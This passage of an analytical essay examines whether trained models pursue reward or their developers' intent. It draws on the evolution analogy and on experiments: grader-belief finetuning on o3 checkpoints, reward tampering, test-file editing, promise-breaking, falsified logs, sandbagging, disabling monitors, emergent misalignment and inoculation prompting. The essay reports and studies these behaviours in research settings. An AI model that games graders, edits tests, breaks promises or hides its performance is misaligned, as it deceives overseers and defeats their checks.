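Byrnes similarly objects that evolution's history so far fits endlessly many criteria for what evolution rewards. The history is exactly what one would expect if evolution were rewarding copies of genes in physical DNA, or if copies in accurate computer simulations also counted, or copies in any other material that does the same job. If people one day move their minds into computers, the outcome could be a total failure by the first criterion and a huge success by the last. One therefore can't simply infer success or failure from the history.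 This is the underdetermination argument again, applied to evolution instead of to a model.

Cannell objects that nobody has uploaded their mind to a computer yet, and that a forecast of failure is not historical evidence of failure. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts uploading as a past failure of evolution. It does not show which of the criteria should be compared with an AI's reward, and Byrnes concludes that none of them is similar enough to that reward to be of much use.

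Cannell's argument is also about what people achieve, while the loss claim is about what a model pursues. Humans could be enormously successful by evolution's measure and still be an example of the loss claim. His argument helps with the intent claim only if fitness is treated as the intended goal. Humans would then be like models that, for now, produce plenty of what their developer wanted while mostly pursuing other things.

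### How far the human case should change someone's mind

Suppose someone thinks a model has a 0.3 chance of putting reward first, a 0.2 chance of putting the intended goal first and a 0.5 chance of putting something else first. If they then learn only that the model does not put reward first, their probability that it puts the intended goal first rises to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

The human case is a different kind of evidence, because it might count against both reward and the intended goal. Write $R$, $G$ and $O$ for the three outcomes and $E$ for the fact that evolution produced people who do not aim at fitness. By Bayes' rule,

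$$P(G \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E \mid R)\,P(R) + P(E \mid G)\,P(G) + P(E \mid O)\,P(O)}$$

The likelihood $P(E \mid G)$ is how strongly one would expect evolution to have produced people like us, supposing that AI training instils the intended goal. Someone who thinks evolution shows that optimisation is bad at instilling any chosen goal might use likelihoods of 0.1 for reward, 0.1 for the intended goal and 0.8 for something else. Someone who thinks evolution shows only that optimisation is bad at instilling its own signal might use 0.8 for the intended goal and keep the other two the same.

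| What the person learns | Reward | Intended goal | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The model does not put reward first | 0 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| The human case, with likelihoods 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The human case, with likelihoods 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Depending on the middle likelihood, the same fact about humans either cuts the chance that a model pursues the intended goal to about a fifth of what it was or raises it by about a third. With the other two likelihoods fixed, the human case lowers that chance if the middle likelihood is below about 0.54 and raises it if the middle likelihood is higher.

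If fitness is treated only as the training signal, human evolution gives little reason to assign a low probability to models pursuing what their designers intended, because no intention failed in the human case. It gives more reason if fitness is treated as the intended goal, or if natural selection is compared with the developers. But anyone who takes either view has to explain why developers would fail in the same way as a process that can't look at its results. The argument from the easier case is an attempt to justify a low probability. The example of dogs supports a higher one, at least for models that are not much more capable than their trainers.

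Another view is that evolution and AI training work too differently for us to learn about one from the other. If so, all three likelihoods are equal, and the probabilities stay at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

### What a learner knows when training begins

Early humans could not have wanted to maximise inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Cannell notes that the term dates from 1964. A mutation that made someone care directly about fitness might have spread quickly, but it could hardly have arisen before minds could understand what fitness was. Even then, someone with the mutation would probably have done worse than an early human who relied on hunger and affection, because working out which action would leave the most descendants takes a lot of thought and is easy to get wrong.

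A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about both rewards and developers' wishes before reinforcement learning begins. The January 2026 essay gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which can write an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness and a decent list of what people would want from an improved dog, but no dog's genes contain anything like that list. Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that modern AI systems encounter human values directly in training, whereas humans never encountered fitness directly.

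Optimists often use this difference to argue against the intent claim, but it weakens the case for the loss claim just as much. If people failed to want fitness because they lacked the concept, we can infer little from their failure about a model that already has the concept of reward. Such a model might come to want either what its developers intend or its reward.

In the numerical example, someone who accepts this explanation should raise the likelihoods for both reward and the intended goal, because people with no concept of fitness would more or less be expected not to pursue it, whatever AI training does. With likelihoods of 0.7 for reward, 0.7 for the intended goal and 0.8 for something else, the probability of reward goes from 0.3 to 0.28, that of the intended goal from 0.2 to 0.19, and that of something else from 0.5 to 0.53, so the human case makes almost no difference.

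A language model has the concepts before it receives its rewards, and human evolution contains no example of that order. Pessimists can reply that plenty of people now understand fitness and still don't pursue it, but these people learned about fitness after their drives had formed, and nothing then rewarded them for acting on it.

A model may have the right concept and still not use it. The same essay points out that a model fresh from pretraining can imitate many kinds of badly behaved characters, even if it has memorised a document describing the values its developers want. Further training has to connect the concept with the model's motives. The essay takes an optimistic view of this, saying that models trained to help people in distress often notice an irrational belief and gently question it. It adds that they sometimes encourage the belief instead, as ChatGPT did in the conversations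 that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

Pope makes a similar argument about ice cream, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of a desire that evolution did not select for. There was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against the desire for it, but developers can penalise a model for wanting the wrong thing. That is an advantage, but only for temptations that come up in training. A model that later invents its own equivalent of ice cream will first encounter it outside training, just as people first encountered ice cream outside the ancestral environment.

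### Evolution as illustration or as evidence

Some defenders of the analogy say that critics take it too literally. They say the real argument is the underdetermination argument, which doesn't depend on evolution. In their view, evolution is just a memorable example, and once it has helped people see the problem, they can think about AI training directly. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into complications, including methods with "no direct parallel in biology".

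This is a good defence against the charge that evolution and gradient descent are too different to compare, since an illustration needn't match in every detail. But if evolution only illustrates the argument, it doesn't make the argument stronger, and anyone who already understood that many motives fit the same training should not become more pessimistic after learning that humans use condoms.

Yudkowsky sometimes uses human evolution as evidence rather than just as an illustration, as he does in item 16. The fictional pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* also cites it as empirical evidence for his view. Simplicia had been hoping for results about AI, such as research on which solutions gradient descent tends to find.

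Evolution can be evidence about AI training even though its mechanism is different. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that requiring the same mechanism would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, since their mechanisms never match exactly. If evolution were the only thing we knew about optimisation, giving it some weight would be reasonable.

One way to judge how much weight the analogy deserves is to check whether it predicts anything else correctly. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists possible examples. For instance, attackers usually beat defenders when researchers try to protect models against inputs designed to fool them, and evolutionary arms races are also very common. Such successes make the analogy a little more credible, but they mostly concern competition and trade-offs. The analogy could be useful for predicting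 those without being useful for predicting what a trained model will pursue.

The human case also matters less as other evidence becomes available. A doctor who knows only a patient's age may rely on national statistics, but she will rely on them much less once she has the patient's test results. Researchers can now train a language model and see what it pursues when its reward and its instructions conflict, which nobody could do in 2005. They can also vary the training and try again, which they can't do with human evolution.

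## Experiments on whether models pursue reward

An experiment can distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers only where the grader and the developers conflict, as in the faulty test on the year 1900. Even then, an agent that returns 29 may just prefer short programs. Researchers can check by changing only what the agent believes about the test. If it comes to believe that the test requires 28, a reward agent switches to 28, while an agent that prefers short programs still returns 29. The software agent returns 28 whatever it believes about the test.

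### What would count as pursuing reward

Turner complains in his December 2025 essay that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. One is *reward optimization*, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. It might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for whatever input its reward model scores highest. The other is *specification gaming*, which Turner thinks accounts for nearly all the reward hacking people had observed in language models by then.

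He has also said what would prove him wrong. He predicts that nobody will publish a credible result showing a model that meets all of these conditions:

- When it can either increase its reward without completing the task or complete the task without increasing its reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
- It came to do this through standard reinforcement learning, and not because someone told it to maximise reward or finetuned it on examples of doing so.
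- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns the reward.

For a second prediction to come true, researchers would also have to show that the model wasn't just acting out stories about misbehaving AI, perhaps by getting the same result from a model that had never read about AI.

Højmark and colleagues use a looser standard. They measure reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scorer of an evaluation or a monitor watching a deployed model. Reward-seeking in this sense is a matter of degree and can vary with the task. A model might reason about graders constantly when it writes code and hardly at all in ordinary chat.

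A model can meet either standard without meeting the other. A model that chooses its quotation marks to please a grader is reward-seeking by Højmark and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't contradict Turner's prediction because it never tries to influence the reward signal. Turner also allows that a reward optimizer might have no internal representation of reward, and Højmark and colleagues wouldn't call such a model reward-seeking.

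Sensitivity to the grader is not enough to refute the loss claim, but Turner's last condition seems too strict. A coding agent that always chose passing its tests over writing working software would be putting its training signal first, even if it never altered the tests.

### Giving a model the chance to change its reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, reports an early experiment on tampering. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials.

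The result worried people who had expected no tampering, since nobody had trained the model to tamper. Turner reads it as support for his prediction, because the model almost never exploited the reward function, even though the function was plainly broken and training had been nudging the model towards exploiting it.

Turner's reading seems right for that model, because a model that put reward first and understood its options would have edited the code far more often. The experiment is weaker evidence about later models, which are better at noticing such options, and no evidence about models that pursue reward without tampering. Turner wrote that there were no experimental data on that kind of reward pursuit, and that nobody knew how to test reliably why a model had taken an action. Højmark and colleagues published their attempt at such a test seven months later.

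### Why the experimenters did not just tell the model

The easiest way to change a model's beliefs about its grader is to state the new belief in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues did this with short Python tasks, adding a note that the grader rewarded one coding style and that someone else, such as the user, wanted the opposite. To check that the set-up could detect a strong preference, they also instructed models to serve one party above all others. Swapping the two parties' preferences then changed how often the models used a given style by more than 90 percentage points in most comparisons.

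Without that instruction, models still tended to side with the grader, but some recognised the note as a test. One model thought the grader's stated preference was a trap and did the opposite. Another sided with users because it thought the graders would really reward that, so it would have looked loyal to users even though it was reasoning entirely about its grader.

The prompts also did not show the increase in reward-seeking over training that Højmark and colleagues expected, and they cite this as one reason to distrust the method. This reason is somewhat weaker than their others, because whether reward-seeking increases is part of what they wanted to find out. They also found that the results depended heavily on where in the prompt the note appeared, and that five further tests of the same general kind gave conflicting results on whether an early or a late version of the model was more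 reward-seeking.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, had already shown another way to give a model beliefs about graders. They finetuned a model on documents describing mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those mistakes. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

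Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim, pleasing reward models, so that they could test methods of finding it. Three of four teams of auditors found it. In a later replication by Anthropic, an automated questioner got a similar model to reveal its aim, at least before adversarial training. Because the researchers set out to instil this aim, the model's behaviour is evidence that training can produce it, but not that ordinary training does.

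### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues also train on documents, but theirs describe only what graders and other people want, not how the model should respond. They train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer the longer for-loop. They train a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks, with prompts that don't mention anyone's preferences.

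Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the experiment, define the result as

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that have some feature $f$, such as list comprehensions. The first term is for the copy that believes the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. The second is for the copy with the reverse beliefs.

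The other party can be users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The law serves as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while coding. Each copy reads about 9,200 invented memos, articles and papers, half about each party. None of the documents shows an AI acting on these preferences, because the model might just imitate an AI that did.

The setup includes a second party because a model's beliefs about one party spread to others. In preliminary trials, Højmark and colleagues took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote list comprehensions. A model taught only what the grader prefers might likewise assume that users prefer the same thing. Teaching it that users want the opposite rules this out.

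In a simple model, the AI follows the grader on a fraction $g$ of tasks, follows the other party on a fraction $d$, and otherwise writes in its usual style. That style is the same in both copies, so it cancels out, and the gap is $g - d$. A gap of 33 points could mean that the AI follows the grader on 33% of tasks and ignores both parties on the rest, or that it follows the grader on 60% and the other party on 27%. A gap of 86 points is much less ambiguous, because the AI must follow the grader on at least 86% of tasks.

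### Testing the method on models with known aims

Before drawing conclusions about o3, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, with one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 points.

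On three other sets of tasks, the method worked for the versions trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the training to please users had worked least well. That is a plausible explanation, but the documents about graders might also be more convincing than the others. They acknowledge that such a bias could distort the size of any single gap. This matters less when they compare two versions of a model that have read the same documents.

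Such a comparison was possible with versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another model with published weights, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood used reinforcement learning on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the files containing their tests. The table shows the average gap in favour of the grader when the choice was between comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Before training to cheat | After training to cheat |
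|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat than Kimi K2.5, which fits these numbers. The documents also don't mention editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to write its loops differently after learning what the grader rewarded. The result for gpt-oss-120b is therefore good evidence that the training instilled a broader inclination to do whatever the grader rewards.

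### The grader's growing influence on o3

Højmark and colleagues experimented on o3, using a training run that was not designed to produce reward-seeking. They took four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, from the part of o3's reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. None had been through safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and both directions.

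They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Four were the sets they had used to check the method, and the other ten put the model in a compromising situation, such as one where it could disable a monitor. They based the result only on the style of the code.

On average, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or the EU law. The gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

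Højmark and colleagues estimated the probability that the average gap grew as 1.000, to three decimal places, for each pair that included the grader, and as 0.62, 0.84 and 0.98 for the other three pairs. These figures account for chance variation in the test samples, but not for variation between training runs. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17.

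The most troublesome alternative explanation is that later checkpoints recalled the documents more often. If a model thinks more often about what the grader likes, $g$ will rise even if the model cares no more about the grader than before. Later checkpoints did mention the documents more often in their written reasoning. Among the longest chains of reasoning on the ten compromising tasks, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%.

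Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the model correctly recalled someone's preference, and the average gap still grew. This is reassuring, but the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten compromising tasks, and none on several. Memory and motivation also may not be separate here, since a model that wants to please its grader would probably be quicker to remember what the grader likes.

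### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the grader affect honesty, since using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody. In this test, the model has to use a restricted editing tool to finish a coding task. To get the permissions it needs, it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool, so it can finish the task only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint read that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy read that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs.

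| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times higher if it believed the grader wanted the task done, while the early checkpoint's were about twice as high. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

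The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents as after it read that the grader wanted the task done, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. Its behaviour changed when it read that the grader wanted honesty. One explanation is that it had assumed all along that finishing the task earned reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as unacceptable, reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

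The 9% result is as informative as the 87% result. In the 9% condition, the model believed that its developers wanted the task finished at any cost, and it usually disobeyed them by being honest. Someone watching it keep its promise could not have told that it was following the grader.

This is the best evidence so far against the loss claim, at least for one checkpoint in one kind of situation. When the grader and the developers disagreed, the checkpoint nearly always followed the grader. This also supports the intent claim for this checkpoint, whatever its deeper motive was. However, the documents described situations much like the test, and the comparison left out other possible influences, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, which might have had more influence than "leadership".

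### Asking for one number and rewarding another

The late checkpoint also favoured the grader in some tests without any finetuning on documents. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint answered 4.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* studies this kind of conflict more closely. The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward over a direct instruction more often than either the early checkpoint or the version of o3 that OpenAI released. It worked out the hint even when the experimenters wrote it in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned. When warned in the prompt that humans would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff.

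These tests come close to meeting Turner's condition about choosing reward over the task, because a model that answers with the wrong kind of number has failed to do what the user asked. But the tests are a narrow set of puzzles, and a model given a strange prompt has to guess what the writer wants. It may take the hint as the real instruction. The repeated warnings make that less likely but don't rule it out.

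### What remained after safety training

The checkpoints had no safety training, so these results don't apply directly to the model that people used. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya for OpenAI, gives some idea of what safety training changed. *Metagaming* is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model was given, as when a player in a tabletop game uses knowledge that her character lacks.

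Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming increased over the same part of o3's training. The table compares the model at the end of that part with the released model on three tests of misaligned behaviour.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
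| Deliberately failing a capabilities test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The drop on the log test could mean that the model had learned to be honest for good reasons, or only that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. On the test where the model had a reason to fail deliberately, both measures got worse.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of recent traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. These rates cover only visible reasoning about graders, so they don't measure how often beliefs about a grader affect what a model does.

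Models that have had safety training also show some evidence of reward-seeking. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader in the experiment with documents. GPT-5.5 also favoured it when Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict in the developer's part of the prompt. When they moved the conflict to the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by only 17 points over users and 5 over the leadership.

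### Grader awareness in the models of 2026

Anthropic describes related findings in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. Højmark and colleagues cite the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes a monitor that checks the network's internal activity for signs that the model is aware of a grader. The monitor found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. According to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

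The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 goes further and reports a test of whether such awareness affects behaviour. A commenter on a forum post by Højmark and colleagues quotes the passages. Most of the time, the awareness looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though sometimes the model seemed to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the awareness by *steering*, which means altering a network's internal activity as it runs. The model earned less reward and dropped some habits that graders encourage, mostly in style and presentation. The researchers saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

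If the model had behaved well only to please its grader, suppressing its thoughts about the grader should have changed more than its presentation. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that reward is this model's first priority, though limited evidence, because steering may not have removed all of its awareness of the grader. Højmark and colleagues rightly describe the findings from these cards as evidence of grader awareness, not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

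Visible cheating is also hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recorded a higher rate of cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent set-up. For example, the model hid code in its submissions to discover what the secret tests contained. This is specification gaming, and it suggests that the model paid close attention to the grader, but it doesn't show whether the model would have left the task unfinished to get a higher score.

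A model's statement that it wants a high reward is also weak evidence about its goals. Turner notes that the model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way people write about AI, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* expresses doubt that the published transcripts from o3 are good examples of metagaming. The experiments that change a model's beliefs avoid most of this problem because they depend on what the model does.

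### Which results meet which standard

| Result | Behaviour depends on beliefs about the grader | Meets all of Turner's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues' test of tampering | Not measured | No, because tampering was very rare |
| Marks and colleagues' model | Yes | No, because they trained it to please reward models |
| Redwood's models that edit tests | Yes, strongly for gpt-oss-120b and weakly for Kimi K2.5 | Not shown |
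| Late o3 checkpoint, style and promises | Yes | No, because it did not try to influence the signal |
| Late o3 checkpoint, numbers | Probably | No, for the same reason |
| Suppressing grader awareness in Claude | To some extent, mostly in style | No |

Redwood's models are the hardest to classify. The files they learned to edit contained the tests that determined their reward, so one could argue that they were influencing the reward signal. Turner would still want to see them choose reward over the task reliably and in many settings. After reading the documents, Kimi K2.5 edited its tests in only 13% of attempts at a task designed to elicit such edits, and gpt-oss-120b in 2%. The latter more often wrote a special case into its program to satisfy an impossible test, which is specification gaming by Turner's definition.

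The experiments are therefore consistent with Turner's prediction, and they clearly establish reward-seeking in the weaker sense. People are mistaken when they cite the o3 results to refute Turner or cite Turner to dismiss those results. His prediction doesn't address whether a model will break a promise because it thinks a grader wants it to.

### Reward as an end or as a means

None of these results refutes the loss claim outright, because a schemer such as the paperclip agent might also break its promise in order to please the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the same team, suggests that current models probably want to please the grader without any ulterior motive. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* supports this view by arguing that a schemer would be foolish to give itself away over a hint about odd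 and even numbers.

The reply is that the late checkpoint hadn't yet been through safety training and had little reason to think that such behaviour would have bad consequences for it. Training might also have taught a schemer to chase reward out of habit, without thinking about its long-term goal each time. The person who replied thinks this particular model probably wasn't capable enough to have a coherent long-term plan, but concludes from its behaviour only that "we can't tell what it is".

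The follow-up proposes an experiment that might distinguish the reward agent from the paperclip agent. Researchers could use documents to change what a model believes will happen if it satisfies its grader, rather than what it believes the grader rewards. If the model came to believe that its scores would no longer affect its future, the reward agent would keep trying to score well, while the paperclip agent would stop.

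It may be hard to instil such a belief without side effects. To see whether Kimi K2.5 would fail a test on purpose, the same researchers taught it that developers would erase its knowledge if it scored too highly. But it sometimes did badly because it believed the erasure had already happened and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.

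## Experiments on whether the same reward can produce different goals

Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. Other researchers have kept the reward the same and changed another part of training, such as the layout of a game or the wording of a prompt. Arguing from the loss claim to the intent claim requires the extra premise that if training fails to instil its signal, it will also fail to instil the intended goal. These experiments are relevant to that premise because, if developers can influence what a model internalizes without changing the reward, a model that does not pursue its reward might still pursue what they intended.

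### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it on 100,000 different levels. The network got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In all of these levels, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

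When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles competently. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The number of coins the agent collected can be misleading, because an agent that is running right will often run into the coin anyway. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they estimated an agent that could not see it would, so it may have had a weak interest in the coin.

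To test whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It did so all 114 times it got there. However, the part of the network that predicts future reward gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference.

The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for that, so the reward and the intended goal are the same in this game. Both the loss claim and the intent claim are therefore true of the agent. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a model could miss its reward and still get the intended goal.

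It does show that developers can change the goal without changing the rule for giving reward. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. An agent that ignores the coin loses very little reward in such training. If it always survives and hits a randomly placed coin by accident 55.5% of the time, its average reward is

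$$10 \times (0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.555) \approx 9.91$$

An agent that always gets the coin earns a reward of 10, so a difference of less than 1% was enough to matter. The training levels also didn't have to include every coin position used in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, they had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

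In these experiments the reward still selects between goals, because running right earns less once the coin moves around. The method works if developers can create situations in which pursuing the intended goal earns more reward than pursuing a substitute. It would not help the coding agent with the faulty test on the year 1900, because adding tests with the same mistake would only train the agent further to get leap years wrong.

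When reward favours neither of two goals, the one a network learns depends on its own tendencies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not rewarded colour over shape. In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained it with twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agent collected every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of the keys.

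*CoinRun* comes closer to changing an agent's goal without using the reward to do it. The paper's alternative agent was designed to infer which goals its training might have been meant to teach. It kept learning in levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no information about reward. This agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. However, this result required a special learning algorithm and a very simple game.

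### Describing the same cheating differently

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic describe a more realistic experiment with language models. They trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed cheating, and gave them hints about how to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in many other ways.

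MacDiarmid and colleagues then used inoculation prompting to give the models permission to cheat, without changing the reward for cheating. The models still learned to cheat, but they misbehaved much less in other ways. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the reduction was 75 to 90% and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude.

Jose and Stastny, of Redwood Research, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or copying in the expected answers. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also did worse on tests of misalignment, including one in which a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague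 for breaking the rules. Models trained with an inoculation prompt did about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

One explanation, which MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest, is that models learn from their pretraining text to associate cheating with bad intentions. Permission to cheat breaks the association. Suppose a well-meaning character cheats on 5% of tasks when nobody has allowed it and an ill-meaning one cheats on 50%. If training works roughly like a Bayesian update on which character the model is playing, one cheat multiplies the odds of the ill-meaning character by

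$$\frac{P(\text{cheats} \mid \text{ill-meaning})}{P(\text{cheats} \mid \text{well-meaning})} = \frac{0.5}{0.05} = 10$$

If the prompt allows cheating, both characters might cheat on 90% of tasks. The ratio of their cheating rates is then 1, so training on the cheat doesn't shift the model toward either character.

This is the clearest evidence here that reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns, because the models turned out differently even though the same cheats earned the same reward. It is weaker evidence that developers can instil the goal they intend, since avoiding blackmail and sabotage is only a small part of what developers want. An inoculated coding agent might care about working software or about following instructions, and a reward agent would probably also behave well if it recognised that it was being tested.

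The effect may also depend on the model or the set-up. Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Satvik Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

### Misbehaviour that comes back

Inoculation may hide a tendency instead of preventing it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, one of the papers that introduced the technique, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The model behaved normally without such a prompt, but telling it that it was evil brought the misalignment back fairly easily. Telling it that it wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also had some effect.

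Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with a few answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual formatting as those answers. Most models trained with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so. But when the researchers used that prompt again after training, nearly all the answers were "Hitler". Some models also called themselves Hitler when told to be funny in roleplay, or when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Results varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts that closely resembled it triggered the behaviour.

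These experiments finetuned models on example answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead learns from its own attempts and usually writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether those two differences matter. They trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then asked them unrelated questions with the same prompt.

| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers |
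|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, written without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model's answers, with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Both changes helped, which may explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic. The benefit of reasoning is less clear than it looks in the table, because the rate was already down to 6.3% when the other model had reasoned but the researchers deleted its reasoning before training. Training a third model, Qwen3-32B, on its own answers didn't reliably help. Nobody has yet tested thoroughly for conditional misalignment after full reinforcement learning with inoculation.

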